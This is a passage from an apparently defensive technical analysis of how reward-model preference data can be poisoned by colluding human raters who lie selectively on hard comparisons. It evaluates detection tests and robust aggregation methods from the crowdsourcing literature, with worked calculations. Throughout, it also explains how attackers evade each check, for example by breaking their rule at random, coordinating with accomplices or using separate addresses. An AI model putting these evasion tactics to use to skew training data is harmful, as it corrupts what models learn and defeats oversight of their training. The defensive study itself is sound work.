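A developer can see a rater's errors on hard items by counting them separately. Psychometricians call the curve of one person's success rate against item difficulty the person response function, and the documentation of *PerFit-package* cites a 2001 paper by Sijtsma and Meijer on using it to judge person fit. A posterior predictive check can turn this idea into a test. Han and colleagues used such checks to compare whole models with the numbers of votes per rater and per item, but they note that any statistic of interest can be used.

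To check one rater, the developer fits the model, draws plausible parameter values from it, and simulates votes on the hard items that rater labelled. Repeating the draw and simulation many times gives a distribution of error counts, and the p-value is the share of simulated counts at least as high as the real one. If the developer knows the answers, the model predicts about 23 errors on the 50 hard items, with a standard deviation of 3.5. As in the lone attacker's example, the test catches an attacker who is always wrong but usually misses one who reverses his own judgement or always picks the longer response.

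When the developer infers the answers from the votes, the check can fail even against attackers who are always wrong. The earlier example had five honest raters and two attackers who vote against the truth on every hard item. The table shows how often each kind of rater agrees with the majority verdict, and how often the model predicts they would if all seven raters had ability 2 and β were 0.1.

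| Verdict used for scoring | Predicted agreement | Attacker | Honest rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all seven votes | 66% | 74% | 62% |
| Majority of the other six votes | 51% | 58% | 47% |

Leaving out a rater's own vote stops him from confirming himself, but an attacker's accomplice still votes with him. The attackers therefore appear to make fewer errors than the model predicts, and the honest raters appear to make more. A two-sided check might eventually flag the attackers as suspiciously good at hard items, but each would have to rate about 500 hard items before his expected excess in apparent accuracy reached three standard deviations, and the check couldn't distinguish him from a real expert.

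False votes can distort the difficulty bands by making a clear item look hard or a hard one look clear. The developer can limit this by estimating each item's difficulty from features of the text or from the votes of raters other than the one being tested, though accomplices can still distort the estimates based on votes.

Honest raters with unusual taste are the main cause of false alarms. Suppose the crowd's verdict favours the longer response on 70% of hard items and one rater always prefers the shorter. He contradicts the verdict on 35 of 50 items, about three and a half standard deviations more than the model predicts. The check correctly detects that his votes differ from the crowd's, but not why.

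### Agreement between pairs of raters

Comparing raters with each other avoids the need for a verdict. Two honest raters who are each right on 55% of hard items, and who err independently, agree on

0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%

of them. Two attackers who follow the same rule agree on all of them. Clear items would be useless for this test, since honest raters agree on 96% of those anyway.

The chance that two honest raters agree on all ten hard items they share is 0.505 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 900. Since 100 raters form 4,950 pairs, a developer who flagged every pair that agreed on all ten would expect about five false alarms. With twenty shared items, the chance falls to about 1 in 860,000, and the expected number of false alarms among all the pairs is under 0.01.

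When raters are assigned at random, it takes many hard comparisons before two raters share twenty of them. If the platform gives each comparison to seven of 100 raters, any given pair shares 0.42% of comparisons, so the developer needs about 4,700 hard ones before an average pair shares twenty. With four votes per comparison, the developer needs 16,500. If 4,000 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons are hard and each gets four votes, an average pair shares only about five hard items. The developer can instead send the same 20 hard comparisons to every rater, which takes 20 votes per rater and lets the test compare every pair.

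Attackers can make the pattern harder to detect by breaking their rule some of the time. If each attacker follows it on 80% of hard items, chosen independently, and does the opposite on the rest, two attackers agree on 68% of hard items. The expected gap from an honest pair then reaches four standard deviations after about 130 shared hard items. However, the attackers' votes now pull the labels in the chosen direction only 60% as strongly.

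The test can't catch a lone attacker, who has nobody to agree with, and it is prone to false alarms when honest raters share a taste. The arithmetic for honest pairs assumed that they err independently, which is false for preference data, where length and layout divide raters into groups. Two honest raters who each prefer the longer response on 90% of hard items agree on 82% of them, and have a 14% chance of matching on ten in a row. High agreement means that two raters apply the same criterion, which they can do without coordinating.

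### Groups in the agreement matrix

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, by Traganitis and Giannakis, analyzes all pairs of raters together to divide the raters into two groups, honest and adversarial. The input is a matrix with a row and column for each rater, where each entry is the share of common items on which the two raters gave the same answer.

The method relies on a pattern in how honest raters agree. Take the simplest case, with two equally likely answers and one accuracy p per rater, and let θ = 2p − 1. If two raters err independently given the truth, they agree with probability

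(1 + θ₁θ₂) / 2.

One number per rater therefore accounts for every entry in the matrix. The full Dawid–Skene model needs K² numbers per rater, where K is the number of possible answers, so a choice between A and B needs four. This count doesn't grow with the number of raters, so the honest part of the matrix has low rank. The adversaries' agreement with honest raters also fits this low-rank structure, as long as the adversaries don't see the honest votes, but their agreement with each other can take any value.

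In the example with two attackers who are wrong on every hard item, the method exploits the attackers' unexpectedly high agreement with each other. Over all 200 items, two honest raters agree 85% of the time and an honest rater agrees with an attacker 84% of the time. Those two rates imply that the attackers should agree with each other on 82% of items, but they agree on 97%.

Traganitis and Giannakis first separate the low-rank part of the matrix from scattered irregularities. They then try to write each rater's column as a combination of the other raters' columns, and cluster the raters by which columns contribute to which combinations. They can't identify the honest cluster from the votes alone, so they also need to know either that most raters are honest or that one particular rater is. Finally, they combine all the suspected adversaries' votes into a single vote per item and count it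 alongside the honest votes.

For a choice among K options, the method assumes more than K² honest raters, or at least five for a two-way choice, each better than random. In principle, it can therefore cope with an adversarial majority if the developer knows of one trusted rater.

Their experiments included adversaries close to selective ones. All the adversaries gave the same wrong answer on a random subset of the items. On the rest, one type answered correctly and the other, which is closer to a real selective attacker, made errors like an honest rater. With 60 simulated raters, 5,000 items and three possible answers, the method detected the first type almost perfectly. It detected the second type when there were many adversaries or they corrupted many items. With 30% adversaries and few corrupted items, it put all the raters in one group and so failed to detect the adversaries.

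The method is weakest when attackers corrupt few items, as selective attackers do. Restricting the matrix to the hard items makes the attack a larger share of the data but removes the evidence against attackers who are always wrong. On the hard items alone, a θ of −1 for each attacker and 0.1 for each honest rater fits every agreement rate exactly. Attackers who always choose the longer response still stand out if the developer codes the answers as left and right in random order. Each of them then looks like a guesser, but they always agree with each other, while two guessers should agree half the time.

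A minority of honest raters who share a strong preference for brevity also agree more than their individual accuracies predict, so the method may group them together and label them adversaries. If the one trusted rater belongs to that minority, the method could label the majority adversarial instead. The experiments give no estimate of how often either error would happen, because the simulated honest raters had no shared tastes and the tests on six datasets of real votes measured only the accuracy of the final answers.

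### Penalties on disputed items

An attacker builds his GLAD score on clear items, so one remedy is to ignore those items when scoring raters. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, score raters only on items that received votes for both answers. Their method uses only the votes to assign each rater a penalty, and high penalties mark outliers.

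In their "soft" version, the voters on each side of a disputed item split a penalty of 1 equally. On a five-to-two split, each of the five voters gets a penalty of 0.2 and each of the two gets 0.5. A rater's score is the average of their penalties over the disputed items they voted on. The table shows the expected scores on the hard items of the example.

| Seven raters on each hard item | Attacker's penalty | Honest rater's penalty |
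|---|---|---|
| Six honest, one attacker who is always wrong | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Five honest, two attackers who are always wrong | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Five honest, two attackers who always pick the longer response | 0.24 | 0.30 |

A lone attacker who is always wrong receives a slightly larger penalty than the honest raters. Two such attackers each receive a smaller penalty than the honest raters, because they always share it with each other while the honest raters' votes are scattered.

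Jagabathula and colleagues prove when the soft penalty works against raters who always give the same answer. If q is the share of honest raters and μ is their average accuracy, the attackers' expected penalty can exceed the honest raters' only if qμ is greater than one half. With an accuracy of 0.55, the honest share must be above 91%, the same 9% limit on attackers as for majority voting. A second condition gets stricter the more often the attackers' fixed answer is right. When both conditions hold, the share of attackers the method misses shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, even if the number of votes per rater rises only with the logarithm of the crowd's size.

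The guarantee is weaker for honest raters. Those with low accuracy are still misclassified as adversaries no matter how large the crowd is, and Jagabathula and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because such raters are hard to tell apart from adversaries. Nearly every honest rater has low accuracy on hard comparisons.

Jagabathula and colleagues also study attackers who see all the honest votes and cooperate. In the simplest case, one attacker reverses every vote of a single honest rater. Every item then has one vote on each side, and the data can't be used to tell which rater is honest. More generally, k attackers can always make some items impossible to label better than by guessing, whatever method the developer uses. To limit the damage, they propose a "hard" penalty, which gives a full penalty point to one voter on each side of a disputed item, choosing the voters so that the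 points are spread as evenly as possible. Raters who take part in many disputes end up with high totals. An aggregation rule built on these penalties keeps the worst damage within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum, but the proof assumes that honest raters never err, which is not true on ambiguous comparisons.

On five real datasets, removing up to ten raters with the highest penalties improved the accuracy of standard aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. Nobody knew whether any of those raters were malicious. In three of the datasets, between 9% and 30% of raters had given the same answer to every item, so removing lazy raters may account for much of the gain.

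Where the right answer is a matter of opinion, Jagabathula and colleagues define it as the majority opinion of the population. An honest rater who consistently holds a minority opinion is therefore an outlier, and the method will penalise him.

### Repeating the same comparison

A developer can also show a rater the same comparison twice. Honest raters often change their answers on close calls, while someone following a rule gives the same answer each time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this inconsistency in honest raters. In the study, people chose between two chatbot answers to their own past questions, with one answer drawing on personal information about them. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

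| Strength of the original preference | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The samples are small, so the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points for the overall rate and about 18 for the rate among slight preferences. The pairs were also unusual because the researchers selected them for large differences in content. Still, the slight preferences are probably the better guide to hard comparisons.

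The test shows each rater some hard comparisons twice, several days apart, and counts how often they prefer the same response. If honest raters repeat their choice 58.6% of the time, an honest rater has about a 1 in 200 chance of matching on all ten of ten repeated comparisons. If the true rate is 73.9%, the chance is 1 in 20, and a developer with 100 raters would need twenty repeats per person to bring the expected number of false alarms below 0.25. Swapping the positions of the two responses on the second showing prevents a rater who always clicks on the left from appearing consistent.

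This test works on a lone attacker and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it is easy to evade. An attacker who breaks his rule at random on one in five hard comparisons will give the same answer to a repeated comparison 68% of the time, which matches the overall rate among the ten participants. He could also recognise the repeated comparisons and deliberately change a few answers.

Honest raters with firm preferences also fail the test. Someone who dislikes long answers will dislike the same long answer next week. Many quality checks reward this consistency, so a developer who screens out inconsistent raters and also flags overly consistent ones could be left with only undecided raters.

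### Votes that lean towards a feature

Attackers who vote in one direction leave a lean that the developer can measure directly. The method is logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a response, such as its length, changes the odds that a rater will choose it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits one such regression to the votes of all its raters together, with twelve features covering length, formatting, quality and use of personal information. To find attackers, the developer would give each rater a personal weight for every feature:

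log-odds that rater i prefers A = g + c_i × (feature of A − feature of B),

where g is the crowd's estimate of how much better A is and c_i is the rater's personal lean. An honest rater whose taste matches the crowd's has a c_i near zero.

On hard comparisons, g is close to zero and the test reduces to counting. If length is unrelated to quality, an honest rater without a lean picks the longer response on an average of 25 out of 50 hard items, with a standard deviation of 3.5. An attacker who always picks the longer response does so 50 times, seven standard deviations above the average. An attacker who is wrong on every hard item shows no lean, so this test misses them, although error counts catch them.

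The developer doesn't know which feature the attacker favours and may have to try many. Testing 100 raters on 20 features means 2,000 tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the developer could flag a rater only if he picked the same direction on at least 40 of his 50 hard comparisons. An attacker who picked his favoured direction 70% of the time would usually escape detection. With 200 hard comparisons per rater, the threshold falls to about 65%, so the test can detect weaker biases as raters do more comparisons.

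Malicious voting is harder to detect on rare features. Suppose the attacker wants the reward model to favour one company, and only ten of his hard comparisons mention it. If an honest rater is equally likely to vote for or against the company, the chance that all ten votes go the same way is about 1 in 500. That isn't convincing when the developer runs 2,000 tests. Even a developer who tested only this feature on 100 raters would need twelve votes out of twelve. Pooling the votes of suspected accomplices, or of accounts created at about the same time, would give each test more votes.

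Honest leans are common, since raters in the public datasets often disagreed over length and layout. The clear items may help distinguish these leans from an attack. Suppose an honest rater prefers short answers strongly enough to decide 95% of hard comparisons, which corresponds to a lean of 3 on the log-odds scale. If his lean is the same on clear items, he has only a 73% chance of choosing the better response when it is the longer one, and makes about 20 errors on 75 such items. The selective attacker makes one or two, because he drops his lean wherever a false vote might count against him. A lean that is strong on hard comparisons and absent on clear ones is therefore more suspicious than a lean that appears everywhere.

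However, an honest rater may put quality first and use brevity only to break ties, and some developers' guidelines might ask for that. This rater's votes would be identical to those of an attacker who always chooses the shorter response on hard items. No statistic can distinguish the two, and the reward model learns the same thing from both. For a feature like length, the developer may therefore care less about who is malicious than about whether the model should learn the preference. A steady preference for one company's products is harder to explain innocently.

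### Gold questions taken from hard comparisons

Gold questions can expose a selective attacker only if they are hard. For an ambiguous comparison, the developer can ask a trusted panel to vote and record the split, such as 12 to 8, instead of a single correct answer. The developer then checks whether a rater's votes over the whole set of gold questions look like random draws from the panel's votes. Accomplices in the crowd can't shift the panel's votes, so this test avoids the circularity that defeats checks against answers inferred from the crowd.

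Nobody appears to have tested this design against selective attackers, so the following figures are only calculations. Suppose the developer picks 40 hard comparisons on which the panel split 60 to 40. The majority favoured the longer response on half of them and the shorter response on the other half. The table gives the expected results for five raters. For an honest rater who votes like a random panel member, each count has a standard deviation of 3.1.

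| Rater | Matches the panel's majority | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical taste | 24 | 20 |
| Always votes against the panel's majority | 0 | 20 |
| Reverses his own judgement | 16 | 20 |
| Always picks the longer response | 20 | 40 |
| Honest, always prefers the shorter response | 20 | 0 |

The two counts catch different attackers. The number of matches identifies someone who always opposes the majority and gives some evidence against someone who reverses his own judgement, since his count is about two and a half standard deviations below the expected number. The number of longer choices identifies the attacker with a fixed direction, whose 20 matches look ordinary.

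Balancing the set helps the developer distinguish honest raters with minority preferences from attackers. If the panel's majority had favoured the longer response on all 40 comparisons, the honest rater who prefers short answers would have matched it zero times, the same as the attacker who always opposes it. In the balanced set he matches it 20 times, and his votes are unusual only in favouring short answers. The developer can balance the set for a few features such as length, but not for every preference an honest rater might have.

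A panel of 20 people judging 40 comparisons requires 800 expert votes, and Jagabathula and colleagues call even ordinary gold questions difficult and expensive to obtain. A 12-to-8 split is also only a rough estimate of the panel's true share, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. The questions become less useful with reuse, since raters who work together can compare notes and learn which comparisons recur. The panel's own tastes become the standard, so if its specialists all like thorough answers, honest raters who prefer brief ones would appear to be colluding.

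## Aggregation and collection methods that limit the attack

A developer who suspects a rater but has no proof can still limit the effect of that rater's votes by changing how votes are combined or which raters vote on which items. The calculations below use the earlier seven-rater example, in which two attackers vote against the truth on 50 hard items out of 200 and raise the share of wrong majorities on those items from 41% to 74%. Removing the attackers' influence can't bring the share below 41% unless the developer also buys more honest votes.

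### Difficulty estimated without the suspect votes

Two attackers who disagree with five honest raters can make GLAD estimate a clear item's β as 0.35 instead of 2, which lets them lie on some clear items as well, with less damage to their estimated ability. Suppose each attacker lies on ten clear items and answers everything else honestly. Their GLAD ability falls from 2.0 to only 1.8 if β drops to 0.35 on those ten items, but to 1.2 if the developer fixes β at its true value.

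The developer can prevent this by estimating β from a source that the two votes don't affect. The table shows how much attackers could still distort three such sources. The penalty is how much one false vote lowers the log-probability of the record of a rater with ability 2.

| Source of β for a clear item | Attackers' influence on the source | β | Penalty for a false vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | None | 2.0 | 4.0 |
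| Panel of 20 | Two members are attackers | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Features of the text, learned from the crowd's votes | 10% of the crowd lies on all items of this kind | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The other six votes on the item | One accomplice | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| All seven votes on the item | Two attackers | 0.35 | 0.7 |

A trusted panel votes before the crowd, and the developer calculates β from how the panel's votes split. The crowd's votes can then change the inferred answer and the ability estimates, but not the difficulty. To change the difficulty, an attacker would have to join the panel, and two attackers among 20 members would turn a unanimous vote into 18 to 2. The main drawback is the number of extra votes. A panel of 20 would cast 4,000 votes on the 200 items, while the crowd casts 1,400. A much smaller panel gives poor estimates, since five honest members all agree on 7% of the hard items.

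The panel could instead judge a few hundred comparisons, and the developer could use those judgments to train a model that predicts difficulty from features such as the similarity of the two responses and the difference in their lengths, as Han and colleagues suggest. Raters can't change the text of a comparison, so a false vote has no effect on that item's β. If the developer saves money by training the predictor on the crowd's disagreements, attackers regain some influence. Suppose 10% of the crowd lies on every clear comparison between a long response and a short one. Average accuracy on those comparisons falls from 98% to 88%, and the predictor learns a β of about 1. Attackers can also lie with little risk of being caught on comparisons that the predictor wrongly rates as hard.

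*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu, 2019) uses supervised learning to train models that imitate the raters and fill in their missing votes. It then estimates the score an item would get if everyone had labelled it. If everyone did, two attackers in a crowd of 100 would cast only 2% of the votes, compared with two of seven on an item they both label. However, the method's stated aim is to reduce variance, and a model trained on an attacker's votes would imitate the attacker.

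An item's difficulty can be estimated without the vote of the rater being scored, at no extra cost. A lone attacker then can't affect the difficulty used to judge him. If he has an accomplice, the remaining votes on a clear item split five to one, which gives a β of 0.8. The method needs more votes per comparison than preference datasets usually have. With four votes, only three remain after one is left out, and they must split 3–0 or 2–1. Without a prior, and with equal abilities, the best-fitting β is unbounded for a 3–0 split and zero for a 2–1 split.

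All three sources prevent attackers from making clear items look hard, or from making hard items look clear by voting together. The second effect makes soft labels less extreme. None of the sources can be used to detect an attacker who lies only on hard items, because β is truly low for those items.

### Abilities that change with difficulty

A model can represent a selective attacker only if it allows a rater's accuracy to fall below one half on some items and not on others. Kurve and colleagues wrote down such a model for their crafty adversary. For a choice between two answers, it reduces to

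P(right) = s × t + (1 − s) / 2,

where s is the chance that he can solve the item and t is the chance that he considers it easy enough to answer truthfully. Both fall as the item gets harder, but t falls first. An honest rater's chance of being right is s + (1 − s)/2. The table compares the two for raters of skill 4, with an attacker who starts lying at difficulty 1. The slopes of both curves are set to 2.

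| Difficulty of the item | −2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Crafty attacker | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The attacker does the most harm on items that he can solve but that look hard enough for a false vote to pass as an honest mistake. Fitting this model to votes would add two unknowns for each suspected rater, a threshold and the slope around it.

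A simpler version gives each rater one ability for clear items and another for hard ones. The model estimates the hard-item ability only from the rater's votes on hard items, and 50 votes are too few to do this reliably. An honest rater gets 55% of them right on average, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, so about one honest rater in five would get fewer than 25 right by chance. The model would give those raters a negative hard-item ability and count their votes on hard items in reverse.

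The next table shows how this improves with more labels, assuming a quarter of all items are hard and the developer knows the answers. The last two columns give the gap, in standard deviations, between an honest rater's and an attacker's expected accuracy on hard items.

| Hard items per rater | All items per rater | Honest raters with a negative hard-item ability | Gap to an attacker who reverses his own judgement | Gap to an attacker who always picks the longer response |
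|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 20% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 220 | 880 | 6% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 900 | 3,600 | 0.1% | 6.0 | 3.0 |

An attacker who is wrong on every hard item stands out after about eight hard items, but a more realistic attacker stands out only after hundreds. The developer could reduce the harm to honest raters by setting negative reliability estimates to zero, so that the model ignores those raters' votes instead of reversing them.

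The answers to the hard items also have to come from outside the crowd, because otherwise two attackers among seven raters can make themselves look reliable. Kurve and colleagues use gold questions labelled by experts. A panel of 20 that judged 220 hard comparisons would cast 4,400 votes, but the same set could then be used to test every rater.

### Algorithms that allow arbitrary attackers

Instead of modelling what attackers do, a developer can rely on a regularity among honest raters and let everyone else do anything. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half the raters to have error rates that vary from task to task and to collude perfectly. Let e_j be rater j's overall error rate. The probability that raters j and k agree is

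1 − e_j − e_k + 2 e_j e_k + 2 c_jk,

where c_jk is the covariance of their error probabilities across tasks. It is positive when the two tend to err on the same tasks, and zero when either of them has the same error rate on every task.

The developer can measure how often each pair of raters agrees, but eight raters give only 28 equations, one per pair, for 36 unknowns (eight error rates and 28 covariances). Kleindessner and Awasthi therefore assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n raters follow the one-coin model, each with a single error rate below one half. With six honest raters and two attackers, every covariance is then zero except the one between the attackers, which leaves nine unknowns. The developer doesn't need to know which raters are honest. The paper also constructs a case in which only half of the raters are honest and the equations have two solutions, each making a different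 half look honest.

The algorithm takes three raters, assumes they are honest, and solves for their error rates. It then computes everyone else's error rates and covariances and checks whether enough raters have covariances near zero. Because most raters are honest, at least about one in eight random trios contains only honest raters, so 35 random trios are enough to include an all-honest one with 99% probability.

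The theorem guarantees that if every measured agreement rate is within a small distance η of its true value, every estimated error rate is within C × η^(1/4) of the truth. C depends on how far the honest raters' error rates stay below one half. The fourth root makes the bound very loose. For 100 raters and 95% confidence, each pair would have to share about 645 million items before η^(1/4) fell to 0.1, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how many votes a developer needs in practice.

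Kleindessner and Awasthi compared their algorithm with majority vote and several earlier methods on simulated and real votes. They report that it clearly outperforms the others when adversaries are present.

The seven-rater example has one honest rater too few to meet the assumption, which requires at least six when there are two attackers. Adding a sixth would fix the count, but the assumption also requires error rates to be equal across items. Each honest rater errs on 1.8% of clear items and 45% of hard ones, so two honest raters tend to err on the same items, and their errors have a covariance of 0.035 instead of zero. According to the paper, its results need only zero covariances, not strictly constant error rates, but honest raters don't meet that weaker condition either when difficulty varies.

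The failure does less harm here than it could because the honest raters all have the same ability. A different set of error rates therefore fits the agreement rates exactly, with zero covariances for the honest raters.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Estimated covariance with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 87.4% | 91.8% | 0 |
| Attacker, always wrong on hard items | 73.7% | 90.2% | 0.075 |

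The algorithm overestimates everyone's accuracy, the attackers' most of all, but it still detects that the attackers agree with each other too often. The result depends on which voting rule the developer applies to these estimates. One of the paper's two rules counts only raters whose covariances are near zero. It drops both attackers and lowers the share of wrong majorities on the hard items from 70% to 41%. The other counts everyone and weights each vote by 1 − 2e, where e is the rater's estimated error rate, which gives an attacker 96% of an honest rater's weight. Two attackers who always pick the longer response would have a covariance of about 0.06, so the stricter rule would drop them too.

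Differences in taste among honest raters do much more damage than differences in difficulty. Suppose that 60 of 100 honest raters choose the longer response on 90% of hard items, and the other 40 choose the shorter one just as often. If length is unrelated to quality, both groups are right 86% of the time. The algorithm would estimate an accuracy of 96% for the majority group and 79% for the minority. The covariance among the minority would be 0.13, larger than that of the attackers in the table, so the stricter rule would discard all 40 of them. Attackers who always picked the longer response would usually agree with the majority group and get the highest estimated accuracy, about 98%.

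The analysis also works best when every rater labels every item, or a random share of them. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) addresses the same problem without requiring so many shared items. When honest raters follow the one-coin model, the agreement rate between any two of them can be rescaled to equal the product of their skill numbers. The algorithm repeatedly estimates each rater's skill from the other raters' skills, discarding the few highest and lowest estimates at each step to limit how far attackers can shift the result. When the developer assigns tasks at random, the algorithm can in theory tolerate a share of attackers that shrinks very slowly as the crowd grows and would still be 16% for a crowd of ten billion.

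Ma and Olshevsky added corrupted raters to 17 real datasets and compared their algorithm with twelve others. It did best on 16, and the ordinary raters in the remaining dataset seemed unreliable. It was not always the best without added attackers, so a developer who uses it when there is no attack may lose some accuracy. The simulated attackers sometimes lied, guessed or copied each other, but none of the strategies the paper lists depends on item difficulty. Like Kleindessner and Awasthi, Ma and Olshevsky assume that an honest rater is equally accurate on every task. The Dawid–Skene model in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* lets accuracy depend on the true answer but not on difficulty.

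Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, drop this restriction. They allow reliable raters' error rates to vary from item to item, and they don't require a reliable majority. Reliable raters must make independent errors and rank the items in roughly the same order as the developer. The developer rates a small random sample of items to determine which group of raters to trust. Without these ratings, attackers who outnumber the reliable raters could submit the same pattern of votes with the items shuffled, making the two groups indistinguishable.

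The method selects the best items from a collection while limiting the loss in average quality. Suppose 90% of raters are reliable, the developer wants the best half of the items, and the permitted loss is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires about 27,000 ratings from each rater and 600 from the developer. The researchers say the number required from each rater is probably not the lowest possible.

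Average quality is also a poor measure of an attack on ambiguous items. Suppose the quality of a comparison is the share of honest raters who prefer the response on the left, and the method selects the comparisons where the left response should win. A hard comparison has a quality of 0.55 or 0.45. If attackers reversed all 50 hard comparisons, the average quality of the 100 selected would fall by only 0.025. That loss is within the guarantee, so attackers could still decide every hard item.

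### Defences built for numerical answers

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang and colleagues, 2021) proposes two defences for tasks with numerical answers, such as a temperature or a score for the emotion in a text. Both start from a weighted average of the raters' answers that gives more weight to raters whose answers are usually close to the average.

In the median-of-weighted-average defence, the developer sorts the answers to an item by value, splits them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. In the maximise influence of estimation defence, the developer measures how much the results change when each rater is left out, then removes the raters with the largest effect.

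Fang and colleagues tested the influence and median methods on one simulated and two real datasets, and both reduced the error caused by the attack. The influence method worked better, but it requires the developer to know that an attack is happening and how many raters are malicious. The median method doesn't require this information, but it becomes less effective as the proportion of malicious raters grows. When 30% of raters were malicious, its average error, measured as a squared distance, was still 14.57 on a dataset of weather forecasts.

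Neither defence transfers well to a choice between two responses. When every answer is A or B, the middle group contains the middle vote, so the median method comes close to a simple majority, which the attackers already win on most hard items. The influence method could make the results worse. If it uses each item's vote share instead of the numerical average, the mean squared change in the seven-rater example is about 20% larger when an honest rater is removed than when an attacker is. Honest raters are more often in the minority on hard items, so they appear more influential and the developer would remove them first.

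### Random assignment and caps

Random assignment makes it harder for accomplices to reach the same items. Suppose 100 raters judge 10,000 comparisons, with seven votes per comparison and 700 per rater. If raters choose their own work, two accomplices can vote on the same 700 comparisons. If the platform assigns comparisons at random, they share only about 42, and not all of those will be hard.

Random assignment prevents raters from choosing subjects they know well, which may make honest raters less accurate. Raters also share fewer items, which weakens every test that compares pairs of raters, including the covariances in Kleindessner and Awasthi's method, unless the developer also sends everyone a small common set. Ma and Olshevsky point out that review sites can't assign items because visitors choose what to rate. They suggest that such sites could recommend random items instead.

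A cap on votes per account keeps one rater from casting a large share of the votes. Steinhardt and colleagues include a cap in their random assignment by removing items from any rater who receives more than twice the intended number, and raters from any item that has more than twice the intended number. Such a cap doesn't stop an attacker who opens many accounts.

The developer can also cap the votes that linked accounts cast on one item. If only one of the two attackers can vote on each hard item, the majority is wrong on 58% of them instead of 74%. Tahmasebian and colleagues note that methods for finding fake accounts in online social networks typically use metadata such as IP addresses and the connections between accounts. Attackers can avoid such links by working from separate addresses. The cap may also take work away from honest colleagues who share an office address.

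### More votes on disputed items

The next table shows the effect of adding honest raters to each hard item while keeping the number of attackers at two.

| Honest raters | Majority wrong, no attackers | Majority wrong, two attackers | How often an honest rater agrees with the majority, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 74% | 62% |
| 9 | 38% | 64% | 61% |
| 15 | 35% | 55% | 60% |

Increasing the number of honest raters from 5 to 15 cuts the damage that the attackers add from 33 percentage points to 20. It also stops the attackers from scoring better than honest raters on hard items. The attackers agree with the majority exactly when it is wrong, which is 74% of the time with 5 honest raters and 55% with 15. With 15, an honest rater agrees with the majority 60% of the time. The two kinds of rater score about the same when there are 11 honest raters.

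Adding honest raters helps by a similar amount against two attackers who always pick the longer response. If length is unrelated to quality, the longer response wins 81% of hard items with five honest raters and 68% with 15. Under the assumptions of the earlier reward-model example, the extra reward that the model learns to give longer responses falls from 1.4 points to 0.8.

Collecting ten more votes on every item would add 2,000 votes to the original 1,400. The developer can avoid most of these by collecting extra votes only on items where the first seven raters disagree, but the number avoided depends on how much disagreement is required. The next table shows the case where all ten extra raters are honest.

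| Items that get ten more votes | Extra votes | Majority wrong on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74% |
| Items that split 4–3 | 270 | 63% |
| Items with at least two dissenters | 440 | 56% |
| All 200 items | 2,000 | 55% |

Collecting more votes only on items with two or more dissenters works almost as well as adding votes to every item, at less than a quarter of the cost, because very few clear items draw two dissenters by chance. Reopening only the 4–3 splits misses many items that ended 5–2, with two honest raters voting correctly and losing to three other honest raters and the two attackers.

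The extra raters should come from accounts with no known link to the first seven. If the developer adds votes to every hard item and one of the ten extra raters is an accomplice, the majority is wrong on 66% of those items instead of 55%. Attackers can also use the rule to waste the developer's budget. If two of them vote falsely on ten clear items, the developer will buy 100 extra votes. But the false votes lower the two attackers' GLAD abilities to about 1.2 if β comes from outside the crowd, and the extra votes make their dissent easier to see.
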